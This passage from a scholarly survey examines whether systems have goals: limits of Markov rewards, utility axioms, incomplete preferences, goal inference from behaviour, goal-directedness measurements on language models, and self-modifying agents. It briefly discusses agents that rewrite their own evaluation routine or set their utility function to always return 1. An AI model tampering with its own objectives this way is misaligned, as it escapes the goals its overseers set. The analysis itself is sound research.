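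One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. To make this concrete, suppose a robot shuttles between a north room and a south room, and switches the lamp on or off in whichever room it enters. The state is simply the room. The owner wants exactly one lamp on and does not care which. Let $n_{\text{on}}$ and $n_{\text{off}}$ be the rewards for the two actions in the north room, and $s_{\text{on}}$ and $s_{\text{off}}$ those in the south room. If the robot starts in the north, the policy that always chooses $a$ there and $b$ in the south has the value

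$$V(a,b) = (n_a + \gamma s_b)(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots) = \frac{n_a + \gamma s_b}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

It follows that

$$V(\text{on},\text{off}) + V(\text{off},\text{on}) = V(\text{on},\text{on}) + V(\text{off},\text{off}),$$

because each side contains each of the four rewards once. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards can achieve this. A Markov reward has to score the choice in the south room without regard to the choice in the north, and the owner cares only about how the two go together.

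Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of these sets. The expressible share fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise. It proves that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function expresses it in both, which matters for systems whose surroundings change.

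The problem mostly disappears if only one policy is acceptable. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that some Markov reward makes any given policy of this simple kind optimal. Because a learning agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, they set a harder test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Tasks they call modal, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", usually fail this test. This instruction concerns what the agent could have done, so an agent that never goes back may still have complied.

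### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. A Markov reward can represent an agent's preferences between histories if and only if they satisfy the four axioms and a fifth, "temporal $\gamma$-indifference". The proof also exists in a form that a computer can check. They state the fifth axiom in terms of preferences between mixtures, but in terms of utility it comes to this: for every step of experience $x$ there is a factor $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures $A$ and $B$,

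$$u(xA) - u(xB) = \gamma(x)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

Having $x$ happen first can weaken or remove the agent's preference between two futures, but cannot reverse it. The owner of the two lamps breaks this axiom, because they prefer "off" in the south room after "on" in the north room, but prefer "on" in the south room after "off" in the north room.

A system that changes itself is also most likely to break the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues do not discuss such systems, but an example shows how this can happen. Suppose a software agent prefers fast code to readable code, then rewrites its evaluation routine so that it prefers readable code. The edit is a step of experience that reverses the agent's ranking of two futures, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. However, the chess-playing agent that makes its utility function always return 1 can satisfy the axiom, because it becomes indifferent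 between all futures. This indifference corresponds to a factor of 0, the value that normally marks the end of an episode.

The software agent breaks the axiom only if a single set of preferences must record what it prefers at every point in the run. Its initial preferences could satisfy all five axioms if it judged every history by the speed of the code, including histories in which its later self cares about readability. The formalism can therefore describe the goal that a self-modifying agent has at a given moment, but it is less able to accommodate the claim that the agent has one goal throughout.

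### The case against optimality

Besides objecting to the fifth axiom, Gaveau and colleagues hold that an adaptive system does not in general optimise anything, by intent or by design. Several criteria apply to an animal at once, and they conflict and cannot be compared on a common scale. A part of the animal may optimise something for a time, but what it optimises readily changes with the context. Where a behaviour does optimise some criterion, they expect that criterion to have emerged from the animal's interaction with its surroundings.

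They also see no reason to think that a utility function for adaptation exists. Even if it did, the surroundings might change too fast for the animal ever to maximise it. Taking up some of the possibilities an environment offers rules out others, so they compare the animal's problem to deciding "which game to play" rather than how to play a given one. Bowling and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the goal comes before the environment, as a ranking of every possible history, and that the environment only affects which histories the agent can bring about.

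In a footnote, Gaveau and colleagues reject two standard engineering methods for handling several criteria. The first adds the criteria up with weights. The second looks for Pareto optima, which are options that cannot be improved on one criterion without becoming worse on another. They reject the second because there are usually many Pareto optima and no canonical way to choose among them. They give no separate reason for rejecting weighted sums, but one follows from incommensurability. A weight is an exchange rate, for example between food and safety, and incommensurable criteria do not have one.

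Skalse and Abate later proved that a single Markov reward can reproduce a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot reproduce a strict order of priority, a rule that judges each policy by its worst score, or a rule that maximises one reward once another has reached a threshold. So if a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine an animal's criteria, no single Markov reward can combine them correctly.

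Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use the axioms themselves to argue that scalar reward does not fit organisms. They think that an organism's drives work as minimum requirements to satisfy, and give the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. Such a goal can violate independence. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, provided that its risk of death stays at or below 10%:

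| Option | Food | Risk | Food if mixed half and half with the burrow | Risk if mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich patch | 10 | 20% | 5 | 10% |
| Poor patch | 4 | 5% | 2 | 2.5% |
| Burrow | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The animal prefers the poor patch because the rich one exceeds the budget. But if it tosses a coin and stays in the burrow on heads, the rich patch comes within the budget, and the animal prefers it because it provides more food. An agent that maximises expected utility would not reverse its preference in this way.

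The example depends on the limit applying to the *probability* of death. The lethal limits that Hamidi and Deacon cite, on variables such as temperature, cause no difficulty by themselves, because a reward function can treat death as the point where rewards stop. Their case against completeness is also weak, because it compares different organisms. They observe that nobody can rank organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, but a grasshopper might still have complete preferences about its own future.

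Bowling later gave up part of the standard picture. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that an agent which has to keep learning should not aim for an optimal policy, because finding one would end its learning. Nor can anyone estimate its expected total reward by restarting the world and averaging. They propose measuring how much more reward the agent would have earned, from each situation it actually met, with a systematic change to its policy. If the average shortfall tends to zero for every change in some chosen set, the agent counts as "hindsight rational". This measure cannot fully rank agents, because they meet different situations. Bowling and Elelimy accept that the world may be too changeable for optimisation, but they keep all five axioms for the goal, so the agent's goal stays fixed while its policy keeps changing.

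### Writing the context into the history

Defenders of utility functions can answer the claim that criteria shift with context by letting the function depend on the context, such as the time since the last meal. The formaliser answered the chance meal in much the same way. Hamidi and Deacon accept this reply for changing weights. It also works for the lamps. If the state records what the robot last did in the north room, a reward of 1 for doing the opposite in the south room makes both acceptable policies optimal and the other two worse. One can treat self-modification the same way, by recording each edit in the history and letting the utility depend on that history.

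The more history a reward can depend on, the more goals it can express, but the less an observer can infer about the agent's utility function from its actions. A reward that can depend only on the last two actions cannot express tasks that depend on an action from an hour ago. With the complete history, a reward can express any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms, but the agent's actions then reveal almost nothing about its utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible utility function that ranks apples above oranges would explain this, but so would one that gives a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. The construction that makes every policy optimal for some utility function has the same weakness.

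The reply succeeds against a strong reading of the 1994 objection. With finitely many actions and percepts, the set of possible histories is fixed in advance, and a function on that set can be as sensitive to context as one likes. But to write the function down, one would have to know how the animal will weigh food against safety after every possible history. If the animal's criteria emerge from interaction, one can learn this only as the interaction happens, so the function exists but does not help anyone predict what the animal will come to value.

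### Several numbers instead of one

One can also relax the demand for a single number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, the utility of a lottery becomes a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, so each number matters only if all the earlier ones are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to agents that act over time, assuming that past events either leave the ranking of futures unchanged or make the agent indifferent between them. They also showed that two numbers suffice if there is one kind of unsafe outcome and any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. Their example is an agent that gives up a high reward to lower its risk, and considers reward only when the risks are equal.

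This theory still rules out circular preferences and, since the independence axiom still holds, the reversal in the rich patch example. The additional freedom it allows is hard to detect, because any finite set of choices that fits a strict order of priority also fits a weighted sum with a large enough weight on the first criterion. A strict order is also a poor model of incommensurable criteria, because it gives them an infinite exchange rate. An animal that gave absolute priority to staying alive, for example, would go any distance out of its way to reduce its risk of death by one in a million.

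Other formalisms give up maximisation in its usual form. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, notes that in much of symbolic AI a goal is a state of the world that the system either reaches or does not, such as "enough paper clips" rather than as many as possible. All policies that reach such a goal count as equally good, so the goal cannot be used to predict which of them the system will follow. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating the reward function, partly because maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret.

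*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares formalisms in 289 ordered pairs and establishes for each pair whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. Abel and Ho list eleven languages for goals and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Greater expressive power helps a designer convey a task, but it makes the claim that a given system has a goal less informative, because a richer language can express some rankings that a poorer one would exclude. Abel and Ho leave open which axioms a goal ought to satisfy.

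### Preferences with gaps

Incommensurability most directly challenges completeness. Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without this axiom in 1962, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation*, 2026). An agent has a preferential gap between two options if it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A small improvement to one option helps to distinguish a gap from indifference. If the person were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in the second country would decide the choice, but someone with a gap may remain undecided.

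The usual way to represent such preferences is with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, which *Multi-utility representations of incomplete preferences induced by set-valued risk measures* (2020) defines as a multi-utility representation. For lotteries, the agent prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree:

$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u] \quad\text{for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

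The economists Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok established when preferences between lotteries have this form. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) mentions cases in which a single decision maker consists of several agents, each with its own utility function. Gaveau and colleagues similarly picture an adaptive system as a collection of subsystems that may each have their own utility functions.

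But suppose the foraging animal has two utility functions, one for food and one for safety, and no risk budget. The rich patch offers the most food, the burrow is the safest, and the poor patch is in between on both. The two functions rank these options in opposite orders, so the theory permits all three choices. It would exclude only an option like a third patch with 3 units of food and a 10% risk, which is worse than the poor patch in both respects. This is the Pareto comparison again, and the 1994 objection applies, because the theory doesn't determine a choice exactly when the criteria conflict, even though the animal must act. Adding more functions can only increase the number of such cases. If some functions rank each pair of options one way and others rank it the opposite way, any choice is consistent with the theory.

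Gaps in an agent's preferences also make its goals harder to infer from its choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who must choose between two options they find incomparable. The person may choose at random each time the pair is offered, and so sometimes reverse an earlier choice. An observer who assumes complete preferences would see this as irrational. If the agent can modify itself, its goal may also have changed between the two choices, and the observer cannot tell from a single reversal which explanation is right.

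## Goals inferred from behaviour

Decision theory starts from an agent's preferences, but someone who watches an animal or a program usually sees only its actions and must infer a goal from them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, assumes the beliefs and desires such an agent would have in its place, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires best. Dennett considers it legitimate to attribute goals to a system in this way when doing so helps to predict it. The intentional stance helps a great deal with a chess program, because hardly anyone could work out the next move from the electronics. A thermostat is a borderline case, and a falling stone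 does not qualify because Newton's laws already give its path.

### A policy and a problem it solves

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) develop a formal counterpart of Dennett's idea. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's complete input-output behaviour but nothing about its insides, and represent that behaviour as a transducer. A transducer gives a probability for each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer, which governs the next step. The two states of the household thermostat, for example, correspond to two transducers, one that outputs "on" and one that outputs "off". A transducer contains the same information as a policy, but its definition makes it easy to describe what remains of the policy after some experience.

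A second transducer, the teleo-environment, represents what the system supposedly believes and wants. It takes the system's actions as input and returns percepts. At each step it also produces a signal, "success" or "no success", which the system does not receive. Let $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ be the probability that success occurs at least once when the policy $\pi$ runs in the teleo-environment $\varepsilon$. The policy is optimal for $\varepsilon$ if no other policy gives a higher probability. The theorist may then say that the system acts as if it believed it was in $\varepsilon$ and wanted to succeed there. Optimality for $\varepsilon$ does not depend on the system's real surroundings, so the attributed belief can be completely wrong.

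Unlike the discounted sums of the basic agent model, this criterion ignores how soon and how often success comes. It can still represent a goal that needs constant upkeep, such as keeping a room warm. If every step has a small chance of ending the run, and each step when the room is warm has a small chance of success, then more warm steps make success more likely.

### Acting as if nothing has worked yet

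Suppose the theorist has found a teleo-environment for which a system is optimal. After one more step, it is almost right to keep the same goal and update the belief by Bayes' rule, using the action and the percept, but McGregor and colleagues show with an example why this can fail.

In the first step, an agent either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot tell X from Y. In X it would need action A to succeed again, and in Y it needs action B to succeed for the first time. For simplicity, assume that the right action always works and that the run then ends:

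| Second action | Chance of success at the second step | Chance of success at least once |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 |

Bayes' rule gives X a probability of 0.9, so an agent that only tried to succeed from now on would choose A. The optimal agent chooses B because, if it is in X, it has already succeeded and its next action makes no difference. It therefore acts as if it were certain to be in Y.

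The general reason is visible in the formula for the probability of success:

$$S(\pi,\varepsilon) = P(\text{success now}) + \sum_{a,s} P(a, s, \text{no success now})\; S(\pi_{as}, \varepsilon_{as}).$$

Here $\pi_{as}$ is what remains of the policy after action $a$ and percept $s$, and $\varepsilon_{as}$ is what remains of the environment after the same step *without* success. Environments that follow a success do not appear in the sum. If another policy did better than $\pi_{as}$ in $\varepsilon_{as}$, the agent could follow $\pi$ until it had taken action $a$ and received $s$, and then change to the better policy. This would raise $S$, which is impossible because $\pi$ is already optimal. So $\pi_{as}$ is optimal for $\varepsilon_{as}$. The theorist may therefore update the attributed belief on the action, the percept and the absence of success, even if the system has in fact succeeded.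 McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. ("Filtering" is the engineering term for keeping track of something that changes while one gathers evidence about it.)

The theorist can avoid this odd rule by counting only the first success. Environment X then offers no further success, so B is still the best action, and ordinary Bayesian updating works. But the theorist now says the agent gives Y a probability of 0.1, whereas under value-laden filtering the agent gives it 1. Both descriptions fit the agent's actions, so they do not determine what it believes.

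### Every deterministic policy has a goal

A teleo-environment specifies a policy if that policy is the only optimal one. Anyone who knows the attributed belief and goal can then work out exactly what the system will do. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), proves that a policy can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic, so this property does not distinguish agents from other deterministic systems.

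A policy that sometimes acts at random is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well as the mixture, so the random policy cannot be the only optimal one.

For the other direction, a "testing environment" can be built around any deterministic policy. This environment returns random percepts and gives success with probability 3/4 at each step, as long as every action so far matches the policy. A single deviation makes success permanently impossible. The policy itself eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, so it is less likely to succeed.

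The broken thermostat that never switches the heater on is deterministic, so it too has a testing environment. It acts exactly like an agent that believes switching the heater on even once would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real system by such a belief would ever be useful, but their definitions don't exclude it.

They call the theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for detecting agents from their behaviour. A test for agency would have to find a behavioural feature that goal-directed systems have and other systems lack. The only feature available is determinism, which the broken thermostat also has. More observation would not help, since the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. The test also cannot exclude random policies altogether, because each of them is optimal, though not uniquely so, in an environment where success never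 occurs.

Everitt and colleagues mention a simpler construction, a utility function that rewards doing whatever the policy does. It tailors the goal to the policy and assumes nothing unusual about beliefs, so it works even if the observer knows exactly what the system believes. The testing environment instead combines an ordinary goal, to succeed at least once, with a belief tailored to the policy. An observer who wants to exclude both constructions must restrict both the goals and the beliefs that count as candidates.

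An animal that finds food may have been looking for it or just wandering about. Moving the food can help to decide between these explanations, but an observer can always invent a belief or goal that fits whatever the animal does.

### A driver without memory

The argument for value-laden filtering assumes that an agent can begin with one policy and continue with any other. An agent with little memory may be unable to do so. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from game theory. A motorway has an endless series of identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second. The driver cannot remember how many exits they have passed, so they must act with the same probabilities at each one. If they continue past each exit with probability $p$, they leave at the second with probability $p(1-p)$. This is largest when $p = 1/2$, so the best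 policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

Among drivers without memory, a random policy is therefore uniquely optimal, and the link between specification and determinism no longer holds. The update rule also fails. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the remaining problem is to leave at the next one. The coin-tossing driver does this only half the time, and a driver more inclined to leave would do better. So a theorist who attributed the original problem to this driver cannot then attribute the updated problem to them.

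The rule also fails in another example from McGregor and colleagues, in which the agent has several memory states and its best policy is deterministic, so the failure does not depend on randomness. The rule does hold for any class of policies in which an agent can follow one member up to a given point and another from then on. But because every physical system has limited memory, there is no general guarantee that the beliefs attributed to it will develop coherently. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may eventually help explain why some attributions are more natural than others.

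### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers had already encountered this ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which takes a policy, or a set of demonstrations, and infers a reward that the policy maximises. More than one reward always fits, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

The standard methods assume that the observer knows the environment. Without that assumption, different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same behaviour. An animal that turns left at a fork may want food and expect to find it on the left, or it may want to avoid food and expect to find it on the right. McGregor and colleagues let both beliefs and goals vary, and note that calculating all the answers would probably be infeasible.

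The early methods also assumed that the agent acts optimally. Later ones allow for mistakes, but this creates another ambiguity, because an agent that pursues a goal perfectly acts the same as one that is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, summarise when experiments can identify a goal in principle. The observer must be able to design new environments and test the agent in them, the environments must be fully observable, and the agent must maximise utility perfectly, even in environments it has never encountered. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

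### Penalising complicated goals

One response to the triviality results is to prefer simple explanations. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A "device" description states directly which output follows each input, while an "agent" description states a goal and derives the outputs from it. Each description has a prior weight, which can be $2^{-\ell}$ for a description $\ell$ bits long, so that every additional bit halves the weight. If the two kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

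$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions give to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ is the same for devices.

The thermostat is also borderline on this account, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as long as "keep the temperature near the target". The network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. The penalty also counts against the tailor-made goals, because a goal of doing whatever the policy does has to include the policy, which makes it longer than the device description without predicting anything more.

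The result still depends on the observer's choices. In a general programming language, one can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal. This lengthens the description only by the length of that program, so the advantage of the agent description has a fixed limit, no matter how much behaviour one observes. Orseau and colleagues consider weights that also penalise slow computation, which would loosen this limit. But their agent descriptions are not penalised for the computation needed to plan, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest counting the length of the goal twice. This correction is reasonable, but the system's behaviour does not require it.

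### Reading beliefs from the internal state

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, let the observer see the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent receives only indirect evidence about a hidden state and earns rewards that depend on that state and the agent's actions. An interpretation assigns to each internal state a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state. Biehl and Virgo accept an interpretation if beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires when an input changes the internal state, and if the system's output is always the best action given its current belief. Their test therefore requires an interpretation to be consistent with how the system works, whereas Dennett's criterion is whether it helps to predict the system.

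Their example is a machine whose internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. Suppose $m = 0$, so the machine is "certain" of state 2. It outputs action 1, after which the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The machine then receives signal 1, which has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' rule gives a new probability for state 1 of

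$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35}=\tfrac14,$$

and the formula that drives the machine also changes $m$ from 0 to 1/4. The interpretation passes because this works for every value of $m$ and every signal.

These conditions exclude many interpretations of a machine, but they always leave a trivial one if the machine is deterministic. Suppose that the hidden state is an exact copy of the machine's internal state, the inputs are random, and the reward is 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine's belief about the hidden state is then correct and correctly updated, and its output is always the best one. Looking inside the system therefore does not solve the problem unless one also restricts which decision problems are acceptable.

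### A matter of degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the question of whether a system has a goal with the question of how well a goal predicts it. Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability. The candidate utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent all levels of competence at getting cheese, and assume as little as possible about anything else. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better the best of them predicts the mouse's choices than pure chance does:

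$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \big(\log \pi'(D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\big)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the mouse's decisions $D$, $\pi'(D)$ is the probability that $\pi'$ gives to the choice the mouse makes, and $|D|$ is the number of options.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of this prediction is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, as does any system with respect to an outcome it cannot affect. Multiplying the utility by a constant does not change the score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure detects that its behaviour is related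 to the cheese but not whether it seeks or avoids it.

When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues look for the one in a chosen class that best predicts the policy's behaviour. If the class is unrestricted, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the class includes a utility function that rewards whatever the policy does. The score is informative only to the extent that the class excludes such functions.

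Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. For example, the measure gives every mouse a score of 0 in a maze without cheese, which seems right, since they themselves point out that every mouse there is equally directed towards cheese. Their point about granularity is stronger. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese or any cheese, and to eat it now or only secure it for later. Each description has its own utility function, and in a simple maze all these functions lead to the same predictions. They also object that the model treats the mouse as the only agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable.

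Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a reference frame, and that any basic science of agency has to accept this. This fits the methods above, which each need a choice that the behaviour does not dictate, such as a prior over descriptions or a class of utility functions. Dependence on a frame does not make a measurement arbitrary. Two observers who agree on a class of utility functions will calculate the same score for the mouse, just as two physicists who agree on a frame will agree on a train's speed. But the observers still need a reason to choose one class over another.

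### Measurements on language models

An experimenter who gives an agent its goal in writing avoids part of this problem, because there is then an obvious candidate to test. Failure is still ambiguous, since the agent may be unable to do the task or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing an agent with what its own abilities would allow:

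$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{score with full use of its abilities} - \text{random score}}.$$

A clumsy agent that does its best scores 1, and an agent that acts at random scores 0.

Researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with three to five simulated blocks, and ran each task 30 times per setting. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate how tall a tower the model would have built if it had measured as carefully in the tower task.

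Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then didn't. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

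These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The method also measures only how far a model pursues the goal it is given. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to give short answers or finish quickly, so a model with a low score could be pursuing the stated goal weakly or pursuing a competing goal well.

Arghal and colleagues studied OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B model as it moved through mazes towards a goal square. They used five maze sizes and six wall densities, with ten mazes per combination and ten runs per maze. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in mazes 7 squares wide to 78.7% in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

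Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. These results fit two explanations. The model may have a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games and not always suppress this association.

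They also looked for independent evidence of what the model believed by training a small classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal in the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal in the reconstructed one, so many mistakes may come from a wrong picture of the maze rather than a lack of interest in the goal. Some of these matches must be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves. For every maze size, slightly more of the model's moves were also optimal in the real maze than in the reconstruction. The approach is still promising, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same actions, and an observer needs separate evidence about beliefs to tell them apart.

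### When the system changes itself

A transducer becomes another transducer at every step, and the mathematics is the same whether the system has learned something or rewritten its code, so the results about updating also apply to self-modifying agents. The software agent discussed earlier prefers fast code until it edits its evaluation routine, and readable code afterwards. If it is deterministic, a testing environment specifies everything it does, including the edit. After the edit, the rest of its policy is optimal for the rest of that environment. On this description, the agent has had the same goal throughout and has only updated its beliefs.

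Conversely, an observer could describe even a simple learning program as getting a new goal whenever its behaviour changes. The observer could do this with the tailor-made utility that Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2016 to show that a change of utility function can produce any change of policy. Behaviour alone therefore does not show whether a system's goal has changed, or how often.

A testing environment is an artificial example, but "fast code up to step 99, readable code afterwards" is a fairly natural goal, and a preference for simplicity does not exclude it. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to switch goals at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, so that a system that rarely changes goals can still count as an agent. A switch at step 99 then reduces the weight of the goal-switching explanation by a factor of 100. A single fixed goal that includes the change at step 99 must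 specify one step out of about a hundred, which reduces its weight by roughly the same factor, so the two explanations come out about equal.

An experiment can do better if the observer first restricts what a goal may depend on. Everitt and colleagues assume that utility functions and beliefs are "modification-independent", meaning that they may depend on the agent's actions in the world and on its percepts, but not on the changes it has made to itself. Suppose an engineer saves the agent's state just before the edit and runs it twice, once with the edit and once with the edit blocked, without the agent noticing the difference. Both runs then have the same history of worldly actions and percepts. The engineer next offers the agent a choice between a fast and a readable version of a program, and it chooses the readable version in the first run and the fast version in the second. In each run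 it makes its choice even if that version takes slightly more work, so it is not merely indifferent. No single modification-independent goal and belief can explain both choices, because they would rank the two versions the same way in both runs, so the edit must have changed the agent's goal or its beliefs. If the engineer can also establish that its beliefs about the two versions stayed the same, the remaining explanation is a change of goal.

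The agent's behaviour before the edit can provide further evidence. If it had always wanted fast code first and readable code later, and knew when the change would come, it would have had a reason to prepare, for example by writing comments early when this didn't make the code slower. An agent that wanted only fast code would have had no such reason.

The restriction needs a justification, because some goals depend on self-modification. For example, a designer might want an agent never to edit its own code, and a modification-independent utility function cannot express that goal. Goals can also depend on the date. Someone can want a coat in winter but not in summer without their values changing.

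## Goals as conditions a system maintains in itself

An observer who infers a goal from behaviour must first decide which goals are candidates. Gaveau and colleagues suggest narrowing the choice by starting from what the system needs to continue existing. Goals and values then depend on processes inside the organism, and an observer can define them without dividing its movements into units.

### From staying alive to following a smell

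Gaveau and colleagues hold that every autonomous system has one basic goal, or "proto-goal", which is to maintain itself as a system. The goal is implicit, so a worm can have it without representing survival. Goals that concern the outside world, such as reaching food, arise because they serve the basic goal, given the animal's body and surroundings.

The basic goal leads to primary goals, many of which concern internal variables such as temperature or energy reserves. Let $D$ be the set of values these variables can take. The primary goal is to keep them inside a smaller region $D_1$, which may shift with the context. A wider region $D_2$ surrounds $D_1$, and the animal is in danger when its variables are in $D_2$ but outside $D_1$. Its inborn circuitry monitors the variables, produces a warning signal when they stray, and generates actions that tend to bring them back. If the safe range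 for body temperature is 36 to 38 degrees, for example, a reading of 35 might make the animal shiver or move towards warmth.

Gaveau and colleagues picture the warning as a group of neurons departing from their baseline firing pattern. When the animal eats, ordinary biochemistry raises its energy level and the firing moves back towards the baseline. The reward is a similar return to baseline in a second group of neurons connected to the first. Other primary goals, such as avoiding predators, are biases that evolution built in, and they do not directly regulate any internal variable.

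In this scheme, a value is a bias towards actions that have had good outcomes. If a random movement returns the animal's energy to $D_1$, that movement becomes more likely. Any other movement with the same result would also become more likely, so the value system contains no stored behaviours.

The primary system mostly reacts after a variable has already left the safe region. Association lets the animal act earlier, as when it learns to flee an odour that signals a repulsive one. A smell that repeatedly comes before food becomes something to seek, even if it was initially neutral. Gaveau and colleagues say that the smell is now a goal in itself and the bias towards it is a new value, and they call both higher-order. A place where the smell is common can then become a goal too, and a goal can lose its value when conditions change. To learn this way, the animal must be able to sense things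 at a distance, and its surroundings must be rich enough to provide useful signals.

Goals and values are explicitly internalist notions, so a theorist can define them in terms of the system's internal structure from the start. Gaveau and colleagues hope that they will be easier to formalise than behaviour, but treat this as an intuition to follow up and leave the detailed circuitry to a later paper. The scheme does handle the chance meal, because only a hungry animal has an active energy warning.

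### Staying within bounds

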